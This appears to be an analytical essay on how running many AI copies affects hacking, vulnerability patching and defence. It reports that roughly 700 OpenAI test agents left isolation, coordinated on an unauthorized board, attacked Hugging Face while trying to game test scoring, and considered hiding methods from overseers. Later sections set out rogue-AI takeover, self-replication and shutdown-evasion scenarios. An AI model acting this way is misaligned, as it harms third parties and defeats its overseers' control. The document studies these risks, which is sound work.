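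| Installing | Every owner of an affected machine | Find the affected machines and try the update on test systems | Permission, a suitable time and often a restart |

Maintainers took a median of only about five hours to acknowledge a report from Anthropic, according to the security company Tuskira's analysis in Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security*. A patch for a serious flaw then takes two weeks on average, by Anthropic's count.

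Companies usually test an update before they install it, because a fix can cause new problems. A repair to how a program handles memory can change its timing, and a stricter check on input can reject data that used to work. Tuskira estimates that this testing takes two to six weeks for ordinary software packages, and longer for encryption or for software built into devices. It estimates that a company needs three to five months to get from the private report to an installed fix. If the whole process takes four months, including two weeks to write the fix, AI copies that wrote it instantly would shorten the process by only about 12%.

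For any one flaw, these steps have to happen in order. But a project can write one fix while it tests another, so the number of fixes it completes in a month depends on its slowest step. Speeding up any other step only makes the queue in front of the slow one longer.

### A backlog that grows with every searcher

Anthropic's search of open-source software shows such a queue forming. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company's count for May 22, 2026. Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97 of them, or about 6%. Tuskira spread these figures over roughly nine weeks, which gives about 25 reports a day and 1.5 credited repairs. The number of open reports therefore grew each day by

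25 − 1.5 = 23.5

If Anthropic had doubled its search and maintainers had worked at the same pace, the backlog would have grown by 48.5 a day. If maintainers had instead doubled their repairs, it would still have grown by 22 a day. To keep up with the actual pace of the search, they would have had to work nearly 17 times as fast.

Tuskira sells security products and may benefit if the problem looks large, but Anthropic's own figures support the arithmetic. However, those figures don't justify calling all 1,596 flaws verified. Anthropic says it had sent 1,129 reports straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. Some of those may be false alarms.

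The May count also came early. Maintainers usually get 90 days before the finder publishes the details, and Anthropic expected many more patches within that time. By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches, or 12%. Between the two counts, the totals rose by about 21 reports and 3.2 patches a day. The pace of patching had doubled, but the number of open reports had still tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

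These rates are approximate because Anthropic removed duplicates and withdrawn findings from the November totals, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Even so, the 90-day window no longer accounts for the gap. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws that Anthropic reported by May 22, about 60% of those reports would still lack a known patch more than five months later.

The backlog is less dangerous than its length suggests. Some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and others decide that a real bug isn't worth fixing, which leaves the report open for good. Maintainers also fix the worst flaws first. By May, they had patched 75 (14%) of the 530 flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical, but only 22 (2%) of the remaining 1,066.

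Outsiders can't yet check much of this. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) called the data "fishy" and objected that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding so others can later confirm that nobody altered the record, but the fingerprint doesn't show whether a still-open report describes a serious flaw.

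Extra searchers find existing flaws faster than anyone can repair them, and each report takes time that a maintainer could have spent on a more serious flaw. The number of searchers is still growing. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access to Mythos for about 150 more organizations, beyond the first 50 or so. Many will search their own code, which they can fix, but others will search code that belongs to somebody else. Two large American banks told the software company Chainguard that they had found flaws in open-source packages and weren't equipped to fix them, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

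### The people who read the reports

Anthropic says the slowest step in its process is human review, which happens before any maintainer is told of a flaw. Its models had produced 37,966 candidate findings by November, and the outside firms it hires had reviewed 6,376. The firms judged 94% of those to be real. Some confirmed flaws were still unreported because nobody had the capacity to report them.

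OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much of the internet's traffic, describes the same shortage in Infosecurity Magazine. Its security address received about nine reports and enquiries a month in 2025, and as many as 70 a month by the summer of 2026. Over twelve months the project received a little over 400 reports, and 43 of them, about one in ten, led to a published vulnerability. The rest took about as much expert attention as the real ones, and sometimes more, because it is often harder to prove that a flaw can't be exploited than to show that it can. If each report took one working day, nine a month would take less than half of one expert's time, while 70 would fully occupy more than three experts and, at the same rate, produce about seven published vulnerabilities.

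OpenSSL's one in ten and Anthropic's 94% measure different things. Anthropic counts any real bug, including ones that someone had already reported or that the maintainers won't fix. OpenSSL counts only flaws it later published, and it takes reports from anyone. Better checking before a report goes out would close some of the gap between the two figures, and the finder's copies could do part of that checking.

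Duplicate reports also waste maintainers' time. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who founded Linux, said that the private security mailing list for the Linux kernel had become "almost entirely unmanageable" because different researchers used the same AI tools and reported the same flaws. Overlap helps defenders when they find the same flaws as attackers, but when ten groups of defenders report the same flaw, maintainers have to read ten reports to fix one flaw. Copies can compare reports to catch duplicates, but they miss some. Anthropic discovered that many of the findings it had already sent out were duplicates of its other findings.

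Another large batch of findings comes from NOVA, an automated system from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. NOVA read the code of 3,915 open-source projects in two months and produced 14,090 findings, about 230 a day, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*. NOVA confirmed each finding with its own checks, and only 85 matched anything on the public record. Unit 42 says it is working with maintainers on fixes, but it hasn't named any affected projects or published any identifiers, so nobody else can judge how many of the findings are real.

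If the findings are real, the work of fixing them will be hard to spread among maintainers. More than half came from fewer than a hundred projects, which would each receive over 70 reports on average. The findings are also harder to check than most. Only 8% are of kinds that typically crash a program. Many of the others are failures to check whether a user has permission to do something, and a copy of the AI can't recognize those without knowing what the program's designers intended.

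### Where fixing does run in parallel

Different projects can work on their fixes at the same time. If each of the 680 projects on Anthropic's list finished one fix every two weeks, the average time for a patch, they would finish about 49 a day, 15 times the actual rate. That average leaves out flaws that nobody has patched, so it probably makes fixing look quicker than it is. Still, most reports seem to be waiting for someone to start on them, and the comparison suggests that having to do the steps of each fix in order isn't what keeps the total so low.

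Firefox shows how much a project with enough people can fix. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its April 2026 releases, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Of these, 271 came from its search with Mythos, outsiders reported 41, and its own staff found 111 in various ways. By comparison, Anthropic's count of patches across hundreds of projects rose by only 532 in more than five months.

Mozilla divided the search among many temporary virtual machines and gave each one a single file to examine. Another part of the system compared the results with known bugs and passed them on to engineers. The fixes were harder to automate. More than 100 people contributed code, averaging about four fixes each, and others sorted the reports, tested the patches and managed the releases. Mozilla describes long days and says every bug needed individual care. Firefox's fixes did run in parallel, but mostly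 because Mozilla had a hundred people who knew the code.

Mozilla also controls when it releases updates, and one Firefox update reaches users everywhere. TechRepublic's *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (2026) quotes Mozilla's Bobby Holley as saying that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." His claim is more plausible for Firefox than for a library maintained by two volunteers.

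Other owners have moved quickly too. Anthropic says customers used its Claude Security tool to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, or about 100 a day. It attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, without waiting for volunteers or an agreed disclosure date. The figure comes from the tool's seller and doesn't show how well the patches worked.

Some changes make many separate fixes unnecessary. Researchers had repeatedly escaped Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that confines a web page, by tampering with objects that a more privileged part of the browser relied on. Mozilla stopped repairing these escapes one by one and made the objects unchangeable by default. In the logs of its AI search, Mozilla later saw many attempts at this kind of escape fail.

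A fix in a shared library can likewise protect every program that uses it, but only after those programs adopt it. NOVA found 1,280 flaws in packages that other software depends on, and 4,141 places where an application's code could reach a flawed package. Maintainers need to write each fix only once, but there are more than three times as many places to update as flaws to fix. Copies of an AI can work on those updates at the same time if the applications' owners allow it.

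### Can copies write the fixes?

The largest test of automatic repair so far was the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied the final in *SoK*. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and fix flaws for 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. The scored part used versions of 24 real open-source programs, which contained 63 flaws. The organizers had planted most of these flaws so that the models could not have memorized the answers.

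A valid patch earned up to six points and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, because a patch saves developers more work. The winner, Team Atlanta, scored 392.8 points, 171 of them from patches, and the second-placed team scored 219.4. Team Atlanta gave each flaw to eight agents of different designs and stopped when one produced a patch that passed its checks. Another team tried 16 combinations of settings and instructions. Writing a patch can therefore be divided like an attacker's search, into separate attempts that are checked automatically. The check took little time, since a program took between 16 seconds and about eight minutes to build.

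Running so much work at once caused failures, and Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to how reliably the systems ran. One program needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the systems. Another team's central scheduler ran out of memory, and its system then produced only more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) tested newer coding agents on the same 63 flaws and checked the patches by hand. A 2025 agent had fixed 33 of them correctly, and the best agents of early 2026 fixed about 45. The team ran each setup only once, so small differences between agents may be due to chance.

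Scores can be much higher when the check is weaker. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 97.3% of 300 repair tasks from an existing benchmark, with a limit of $5 per task. As in *BountyBench*, a patch had to stop only one supplied attack. The flaws were also public, so the model may have memorized the developers' fixes.

The password-manager company 1Password used newer flaws and a stricter standard in a study called FLAWED, which it summarizes in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Its researchers chose six serious vulnerabilities in software such as Linux, Chrome and the Exim mail server, each of which took changes in several places to fix. In *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), Hoodlet, a co-author of the study, says the team wanted flaws less than two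 months old because models may have seen the fixes for older ones.

ChatGPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches per vulnerability, under three technical setups and nine sets of instructions, some deliberately wrong. The researchers discarded 400 attempts in which a model had searched for the official fix, leaving 6,080.

| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and changed nothing else that mattered | 26.0% |
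| Fixed the flaw but changed how the program behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The models produced clean fixes 31% of the time when given correct information about the flaw and how to fix it, but only 15% of the time when given wrong information, so a mistake made while checking the report can spoil the fix. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw were fragile. To fix a flaw in Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, both models often filtered dangerous characters out of the input, when a sound fix would have replaced the component that made those characters dangerous.

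These percentages are rough. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) is hostile to the study, but it points to real weaknesses that the study itself reports. The two models graded the patches, including their own, and their grades matched the researchers' judgment only 65.9% of the time. For the Linux flaw, 248 of 783 patches repeated an error from the maintainers' own first fix, and the graders caught 24 of them. The true rate of clean fixes could therefore be lower than 26%. It could also be higher with better tools, since 1Password says critics thought its cost limits and default settings had held the models back. The Linux maintainers got their first fix wrong too, and the study didn't measure how often people make such mistakes.

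Running more copies makes it more likely that at least one patch is clean, but somebody still has to pick it out. An attempt with Opus 4.8 cost $2.81, so 20 attempts would cost about $56. If each had an independent 26% chance of producing a clean patch, at least one would succeed 99.8% of the time. The real figure would be lower, because success varied widely from one flaw to another. Suppose a checker then classifies patches correctly 66% of the time, whether they are clean or faulty. Out of 1,000 patches, it would pass 172 of the 260 clean ones and 252 of the 740 faulty ones, so about 60% of the patches it passed would still be faulty.

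Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches has become easier than verifying them. It recommends running the patched program to check it, with human experts as the final reviewers for now. Copies of an AI can help verify patches by attacking each patched program in different ways. In the DARPA final, two teams fuzzed their patched programs to look for incomplete fixes. Fuzzing catches patches that leave a hole partly open, but not patches that silently stop a program from accepting legitimate data.

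### The race that a fix starts

Microsoft releases most of its security updates on a Tuesday, and Akamai's *Patch Wednesday* notes that people in the field call the next day "Exploit Wednesday". Attackers hurry to work out the flaw from the update before most organizations have installed it. Defenders study the same changes to detect attacks. Comparing the old and new versions can narrow the search from a whole program to a few lines, so an attacker doesn't need the best model to find the flaw.

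Palo Alto Networks estimates that organizations take 55 days on average to install a patch. If machines received it at an even pace over 110 days, which gives that average, 91% of them would still lack it on day 10. An attacker who needed a week to turn the patch into an exploit would find almost every target unpatched, so using more copies to cut that week to a day would gain little. If defenders reduced the average installation time to five days, still at an even pace, every machine would be protected by day 10.

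Secrecy slows the attacker a little. Mozilla normally keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after it ships the fixes. Open-source projects have fewer ways to hide a fix, because the change often appears in public code before release. Large batches of fixes used to slow attackers somewhat, since they had to work out which changes mattered, but copies of an AI can examine hundreds of changes at once.

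So if maintainers publish ten times as many fixes and owners install them no sooner, attackers have ten times as many known flaws to work from. But not every machine needs each fix urgently. In an illustrative example from Tuskira, a company runs 1,200 instances of the web server nginx, which has a critical flaw. Only three need emergency work once the company excludes those that don't use the affected feature, can't be reached from outside or have other protection. Copies of an AI can divide this sorting well, because each can examine a different machine.

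### Joint repair programs

Industry groups and the US government announced several programs in the middle of 2026 to add labor or organization to the slow steps. Infosecurity Magazine describes the main ones:

- Lightwell, from IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat, has a $5 billion investment and 20,000 engineers. Customers report flaws in the exact versions they run, and Red Hat writes, builds and signs a fix for each version.
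- Athena, from Chainguard, collects flaws that its members have found, patches them privately and gives members the repaired versions before the flaws become public.
- Akrites, from the Linux Foundation, plans a shared response team for open-source projects and one standard way to report flaws. Anthropic and OpenAI are among its partners.
- Gold Eagle, a US government program, is meant to become a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

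The most concrete figure is for Athena, which had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, a few weeks after its launch, according to Chainguard's chief executive. "Processed" doesn't mean fixed, and maintainers already receive many reports. We don't yet know how many flaws Akrites, Lightwell or Gold Eagle have repaired, so for now they show how seriously banks, software companies and the White House take the shortage, but not that it is easing.

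The designs address different parts of the problem. A shared reporting channel such as the one Akrites plans could remove duplicates before they reach the maintainers, which is what the Linux kernel's developers need most. Lightwell adds paid engineers. It also fixes the version a customer already runs, which may spare the customer the chain of upgrades a new version can force and some of the testing they require. But Red Hat still coordinates each fix with the project that owns the code, so the same few maintainers may have to review it.

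Private repair also lets Athena's members install a fix before the public learns of the flaw, while everyone else stays exposed without knowing it. As more members receive the repaired versions, it becomes more likely that one will leak and an attacker will use it to find the flaw. The number of flaws reported to a program doesn't show whether the program is worth that risk. It would be more useful to know how many fixes the original projects accept and how long ordinary users wait for a fix.

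### Which delays could change

The technical delays, such as builds and long tests, are real but mostly short. Devices that can't accept updates are the main exception.

Staff shortages cause much longer waits. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow its reports because they needed more time to design patches. Money could help, and OpenSSL's article argues that companies which depend on such projects should pay for them as infrastructure. But someone new to an encryption library can't judge its flaws on the first day. Copies of an AI could relieve the shortage sooner if maintainers relied on the copies' judgment, but maintainers have good reason to hesitate, given the FLAWED results.

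Companies spend weeks testing updates because they don't trust them yet, and this accounts for much of the time between release and installation. Copies of an AI could run many of those tests at once, on systems that imitate the company's own. A company that has seen hundreds of updates pass such tests might install the next one within a day.

Other delays come from rules that a company could simply decide to change. It may install updates only on certain dates or require several managers to approve each one. Tuskira found that most companies begin serious work only when a public advisory appears, and about 95% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by May had no advisory. A company that followed changes to the projects' code directly could start earlier.

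How much extra copies speed up fixing depends on which steps they can shorten. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fix takes 120 days to reach a company's machines. The bug report waits 40 days for a maintainer, writing the fix takes 11, builds and tests take 3, and the company takes 66 to approve and install it. By Amdahl's law, if copies take over only the writing, the whole process becomes at most 1.1 times as fast. If they could shorten everything except the builds and tests, it could become up to 40 times as fast.

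Some of the waiting protects users, however. Finders usually hold back the details for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. A shorter period would pressure slow maintainers, but it would also expose users of any project that still couldn't keep up.

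## Whether one opening is enough and whether many attempts give the attacker away

Because fixes take so long to arrive, an attacker with many copies can usually find a flaw that hasn't been fixed. But a single flaw rarely leads straight to the data an intruder wants, despite the old saying that an attacker needs to succeed only once. Each attempt against a live system may also alert its owner. How much extra copies help therefore depends on how many defenses the attacker must get past one after another and on what happens after a failed attempt.

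### Several defenses in a row

A company might have a firewall, passwords, limits on what each account can do, and software that looks for intruders. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a paper for the 2026 Workshop on the Economics of Information Security, calculates how well such layers hold if AI greatly increases the number of attacks. Let p be the chance that one defense fails to stop an attack, n the number of defenses and N the number of attacks. An attack has to get past all n defenses, so the chance that at least one attack succeeds is

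1 − (1 − p^n)^N

If three defenses each fail independently 10% of the time, a single attack has a 0.1% chance of getting past all of them. The chance that at least one attack succeeds is 9.5% with 100 attacks and 63% with 1,000. Adding a fourth defense of the same quality lowers the chance for 1,000 attacks to 9.5%.

As long as a break-in remains unlikely, a defender can offset ten times as many attacks by adding about

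log(10)/log(1/p)

defenses. That is one extra defense at p = 0.1, about 3.3 at p = 0.5, and about 22 at p = 0.9. Lohn concludes that small increases in the number of defenses can make up for exponential increases in the number of attacks. In his example, ten defenses that each fail 43% of the time keep the chance of a break-in by any of five attackers at one in a thousand. By the same formula, keeping it there against five million attackers takes about 26 defenses. Lohn acknowledges that each new defense can slow people's work, annoy them or cost money, so few companies would call 16 more of them a small increase.

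Lohn defines p as the chance that a defense "fails or is irrelevant". A firewall may be irrelevant to an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, so a company can't find n by counting the security products it has bought. He also gives every defense the same p, which is cautious. Two defenses that each fail 50% of the time let through 25% of attacks, while two that fail 10% and 90% of the time have the same average failure rate but let through only 9%.

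The formula doesn't hold when defenses share a weakness. Suppose each attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of obtaining an administrator's password that opens every layer. Then across 1,000 attacks, there is at least a 63% chance that one or more succeed, whether the company has three layers or thirty. To get below 63%, the company has to make the password harder to obtain or stop it from opening every layer.

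The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which favors the attacker. Lohn notes that today's large automated attacks, such as worms (programs that spread themselves from machine to machine), typically all fail or all succeed against a given target because they repeat one technique. If all 1,000 attacks on the three defenses used the same technique, their combined chance of success would be 0.1% rather than 63%. Lohn considers what would happen if AI made every attempt different. Copies of one model would probably fall between these two cases because they share blind spots.

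### Defenses that only buy time

Some defenses slow an intruder down long enough for somebody to notice. If an intruder needs time τ to get past each of n such defenses, and defenders discover intruders at a rate of λ, Lohn puts the chance of getting past them all unnoticed at

e^(−λτn)

Suppose an intruder needs an hour to get past each defense, and defenders need an hour on average to discover an intruder. The intruder's chance of getting past five defenses undetected is then 0.7%. If defenders need two hours on average, the chance rises to 8%, and it would take ten defenses to bring it back to 0.7%.

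If AI makes both sides ten times as fast, λτ stays the same and so does any single intrusion's chance of success. But each attacker can attempt ten times as many intrusions in a month. Lohn doubts that everything will speed up equally. Stolen files still travel only as fast as the network allows, and attackers often move slowly on purpose because fast movement sets off alerts.

### When one alarm ends the campaign

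The attempts formula treats a failed try as harmless. Suppose instead that each try succeeds with chance p and exposes the whole campaign with chance q, after which the defender shuts out every copy. A try that does both counts as a success. The attacker's chance of eventual success, P, is the chance of succeeding on this try plus the chance of surviving it and succeeding later:

P = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)P

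Solving for P gives

P = p/(p + q − pq)

however many tries the attacker can afford. With p = 1% and q = 5%, the chance is 17%. Without alarms, 300 tries would have a 95% chance. Such a campaign lasts about 17 tries on average, and there is less than a 5% chance that it is still going after 50, so most of a large supply of copies would never get a turn.

Running more copies doesn't change p or q, but running more capable copies can. Doubling p to 2% raises the attacker's chance from 17% to 29%, and halving q has almost the same effect. Attackers can also raise p by practicing. Offline work that meets Heelan's conditions for automated search sets off no alarms, so an attacker can test thousands of exploits on its own machines and use only the best one on the target.

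An alarm stops an attacker only if defenders act on it. If they act on only one alarm in ten, q falls from 5% to 0.5% and the attacker's chance of success rises to 67%.

Lohn models attackers who learn as they face layered defenses with alarms. Once an attacker gets past a defense, it can always do so again, until somebody detects the attacker and repairs everything. In his example, 100,000 attackers face 15 defenses, each of which takes 20 attempts to break on average, and every attempt has a 5% chance of detection. He puts the chance of at least one break-in below 5%.

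That is much too low for the situation he describes. His formula assumes every attacker needs the average number of attempts, but some need far fewer, and they are the most likely to finish unnoticed. With p and q both at 5%, an attacker has a 51% chance under the alarm formula of getting past one defense before detection, and about one chance in 22,000 of getting past all 15. Among 100,000 attackers, four or five would succeed on average, so the chance of at least one break-in is about 99%. It takes 22 defenses to bring that below 5%. Lohn's general point still holds, since seven more defenses are enough, but his example greatly overstates the protection that 15 provide.

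His model also leaves out an effect that helps defenders. When a company resets a password or fixes a flaw because of one attacker, it also stops any others who were relying on the same password or flaw. This matters more if the attackers are copies of one AI, because they are likely to find the same openings.

### Spreading out or striking together

An attacker can get around the alarms by spreading its attempts over targets that do not share warnings. If it tries once at each of 300 companies, again with p = 1% and q = 5%, it has a 95% chance of at least one break-in. On average, it breaks into three companies and about 15 notice something. If it keeps trying at each company until it gets in or gets caught, it can expect about 50 break-ins.

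Suppose the first company to notice an attempt could tell the others enough to block the whole campaign. If the attacker made its attempts one after another, the 300 companies would act as a single target, and the chance of any break-in would fall back to 17%. Real warnings would help less, because a description of one technique doesn't stop a copy of the AI that uses a different one.

An attacker with a single target can launch many tries at once and finish them before defenders can respond. The table, however, is based on tries that come in rounds, where an alarm in one round ends the campaign before the next.

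| Tries in each round | Chance of eventually getting in |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 50 | 41% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 300 | 95% |

The number of tries in a round depends on the number of copies and the response time. If each copy makes one try a minute, ten copies make 100 tries against a defender who takes ten minutes to respond, but only ten against one who takes a minute. The faster response cuts the attacker's chance from 64% to 21%, the same reduction as removing nine of the ten copies.

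Making 300 attempts at once also sets off about 15 alarms, so the defender starts looking for an intruder just as the attacker finds an opening. This may not matter to a thief who can take the data immediately, but it matters a lot to one who still has to move through the network.

Extra copies help an intruder against a single target mainly by completing more tries before the defender responds. They also help against many targets, as long as the targets don't warn one another.

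### Seven hundred agents against one company

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a well-documented case of many copies working on one target. The agents came from OpenAI's internal security tests, but OpenAI had not asked them to attack the company. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records for METR, which tests AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 took part in the attack, and most were trying to find out how the test scored their work.

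About 95% of the agents involved were instances of the same internal research model, and most of the rest were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the internal model as comparable in scale to Sol.

The agents divided some of the work deliberately. Before the attack, one agent took charge of several projects and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The agents it chose often passed parts of their work to others. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that traced back to this agent. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and assigned participants to separate "lanes". But many joined without an assignment. When an AI analyzed 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, it listed an assignment or division of labor among the reasons for only 25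 of them.

The agents also got in one another's way and duplicated work, which the main coordinator complained about. Two agents set up personal mailboxes on the board about five hours apart, the second apparently unaware of the first. The rules the agents made for reserving shared resources and vetoing one another's plans worked only some of the time. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and triggered an action nobody wanted. Mieczkowski and colleagues saw similar trouble in teams of five or fewer.

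One agent made both of the discoveries that started the attack. About eleven hours after the second, a different agent gained much deeper access. Hundreds of others joined in between, and the message board let them use each discovery without repeating it. Communication gave the agents an advantage, but they still had to wait for each discovery before building on it.

The number of agents had already given them away once. On July 4, agents in earlier tests used one of OpenAI's internal systems so heavily that it went down, which led to a security investigation the next day. OpenAI paused some tests and replaced the system, which erased the agents' messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and within a day new agents were communicating again. The exposure only interrupted the campaign, whereas in the alarm model it would have ended it.

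According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's technical report shows that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs before the attack. Hugging Face seems to have had no warning. When it disclosed the attack on July 16, it still didn't know which model was responsible.

At least one agent may have seen that the others could expose it. It considered not sharing a method until it had finished with it, apparently because somebody might fix the weakness if many agents used the same method. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure that this is what the agent meant.

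### How quickly the victim responded

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the language model that sorts the company's security alerts raised the alarm, and that connections among several alerts revealed the intrusion. By then the agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, they were inside for roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. In terms of the table, hundreds of copies can make an enormous number of attempts if the response takes days, and far fewer if it takes minutes.

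The attack had mostly died down before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13. Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was. So we can't tell how far the agents would have gone, or whether Hugging Face's response would have stopped all 700.

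AI was more clearly useful for working out what had happened. Hugging Face ran analysis agents over a log of more than 17,000 events, which it estimated cut the work from days to hours. The agents reconstructed the order of events, identified the passwords and keys the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face's later *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion* counts about 17,600 actions over five days, with a peak on the third.

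*Cyber-Capable AI Agents* treats Hugging Face's claims about the incident, including the time saved, as preliminary until independently confirmed. The company lost some time at the start because the commercial models it tried refused to process the attack data. Their safety filters couldn't distinguish a company investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to a model it could run on its own machines, and it advises other defenders to have one ready.

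Wijk and colleagues also used AI to investigate. Three people spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 agent records, many of them millions of tokens long, and used about $400,000 of model credit. They say they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI. But their analysis agents made mistakes that took the investigators a while to catch, and that a careful person with enough time would mostly have avoided. Such mistakes would matter more to a defender who is about to shut down part of a network.

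### What the numbers added

Wijk and colleagues believe the agents achieved some things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. In some experiments, an agent risked ending its own run to produce information that only the others could use. But Wijk and colleagues also say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents' main goal was to find a general way to fool the test's scoring, and they never did so during the period studied.

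Nobody ran the same attack with seven agents, or with 700 that couldn't communicate, so there is nothing to compare the result with. If each agent had an independent 1% chance of finding the first opening, 700 agents would almost certainly have succeeded where a lone agent would almost certainly have failed. If each had a 50% chance, a handful would have been enough, and the attack would have looked much the same.

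The swarm was also large partly because it had already succeeded. Hundreds of agents turned to Hugging Face only after one of them had found an opening, so their number can't explain how that agent found it. Run budgets also varied: some agents could work for days, and the main coordinator of the earlier projects had a much larger budget than the agent whose work it took over. A few long runs may therefore have contributed as much as the hundreds of extra agents.

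We know about this swarm because it got in. Failed swarms are less likely to prompt a public investigation, and without a count of them, nobody can say how often 700 agents would succeed against a company like Hugging Face.

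## A small rogue AI against a large coalition

The agents that attacked Hugging Face far outnumbered the people who had to stop them. A rogue AI that tried to gain power would probably be outnumbered itself, because the companies and governments opposing it could run many more copies than it could. People disagree about whether it would stay outnumbered and how much the extra copies would help its opponents.

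### The argument from numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, argues that AIs would not have to be cleverer than people to defeat them. He imagines that around 2036 a company trains the first AI that can do any job a person can do remotely. The company could then use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That number equals 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more chips, and could also find ways to run more copies on each chip.

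People could try to switch off the servers. Karnofsky expects a large population of AIs to get around this, for example by bribing or blackmailing people to rent servers for them, or by faking records so that a company believes its copies are still working for it.

But Karnofsky assumes that AIs around the world coordinate against humanity, including many that people are counting on for help, so his rogue AIs aren't a small minority. A coalition with more copies would then have no advantage, because its copies would join the other side. He makes this assumption to explore what would follow and leaves the reasons for it to later essays. His argument is therefore a good reason to worry about whether AIs stay loyal, but it applies much less to a rogue that faces millions of AIs still doing what people want.

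A reply to Karnofsky finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that hundreds of millions of copies would be usable, or necessary. Nobody knows how to manage that many new workers within a year. Much of their output would be designs and plans, which still need factories, trials and regulators' approval before they have any value. That objection is stronger for an AI economy than for a hacking campaign, because searching code doesn't require a factory. Whether that many copies are necessary matters more here, because a rogue AI doesn't need hundreds of millions if a few thousand are enough to break into important systems.

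AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* gives a lower figure than Karnofsky's. It predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies of an AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. If that speed translated fully into output, the copies would do the work of 50 million people. These figures are for a developer, and a rogue AI could match them only by controlling a developer's chips.

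### An AI that copies itself

A rogue AI could also start with almost nothing. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) describes an AI that opens a cloud account, pays for a machine, installs its own weights there and starts another copy. Suppose the hardware for each copy costs $1 an hour. If each copy earns $1.10 an hour and spends the profit on new copies, the population grows by 10% an hour and doubles about every seven hours. The population shrinks if each copy earns only 95 cents an hour.

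Segerie expects the growth to level off eventually, since no market can absorb unlimited copies. He worries more that nobody could get rid of the AI, because it could spread again after surviving in just one place. He puts the chance of a gradual, irreversible loss of control at 60% if the AI could also adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown. He doesn't expect the first AIs with this ability to kill everyone.

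A rogue AI that steals computing power does not have to rent it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an experimental worm that ran on computing power stolen from its victims, so each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra.

Segerie's critics reply that such an AI would fall behind. It would have to improve as fast as the leading developers' AIs, with far fewer chips, while people kept trying to find it and shut it down. It would also become easier to find as it grew, because more copies would open more accounts and move more money. These critics worry more about the millions of copies that companies will put to work on sensitive tasks, because those copies will already have hardware and access.

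Others think people could limit a rogue AI's size but would struggle to eliminate it. It could divide itself into dozens or hundreds of cells, each with its own hardware and security, so that finding one doesn't expose the rest. If investigators had an independent 90% chance of finding each of 100 cells in a given month, their chance of finding all 100 in the first month would be less than 1 in 30,000.

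Investigators don't have to find them all at once, however. If they find a share d of the cells each month and every surviving cell starts g new ones, the number of cells is multiplied each month by

(1 − d) × (1 + g)

If the coalition finds and shuts down 90% of the cells each month (d = 90%) and each survivor starts five new ones (g = 5), 100 cells become 60 after a month, then 36, and the rogue eventually dies out. If it shuts down only 50%, the 100 cells become 300 after a month. The coalition therefore has to remove cells faster than the survivors replace them. Extra copies of its own AI could examine more payments and network traffic, but a cloud company or a court might still have to act before anyone could turn a machine off.

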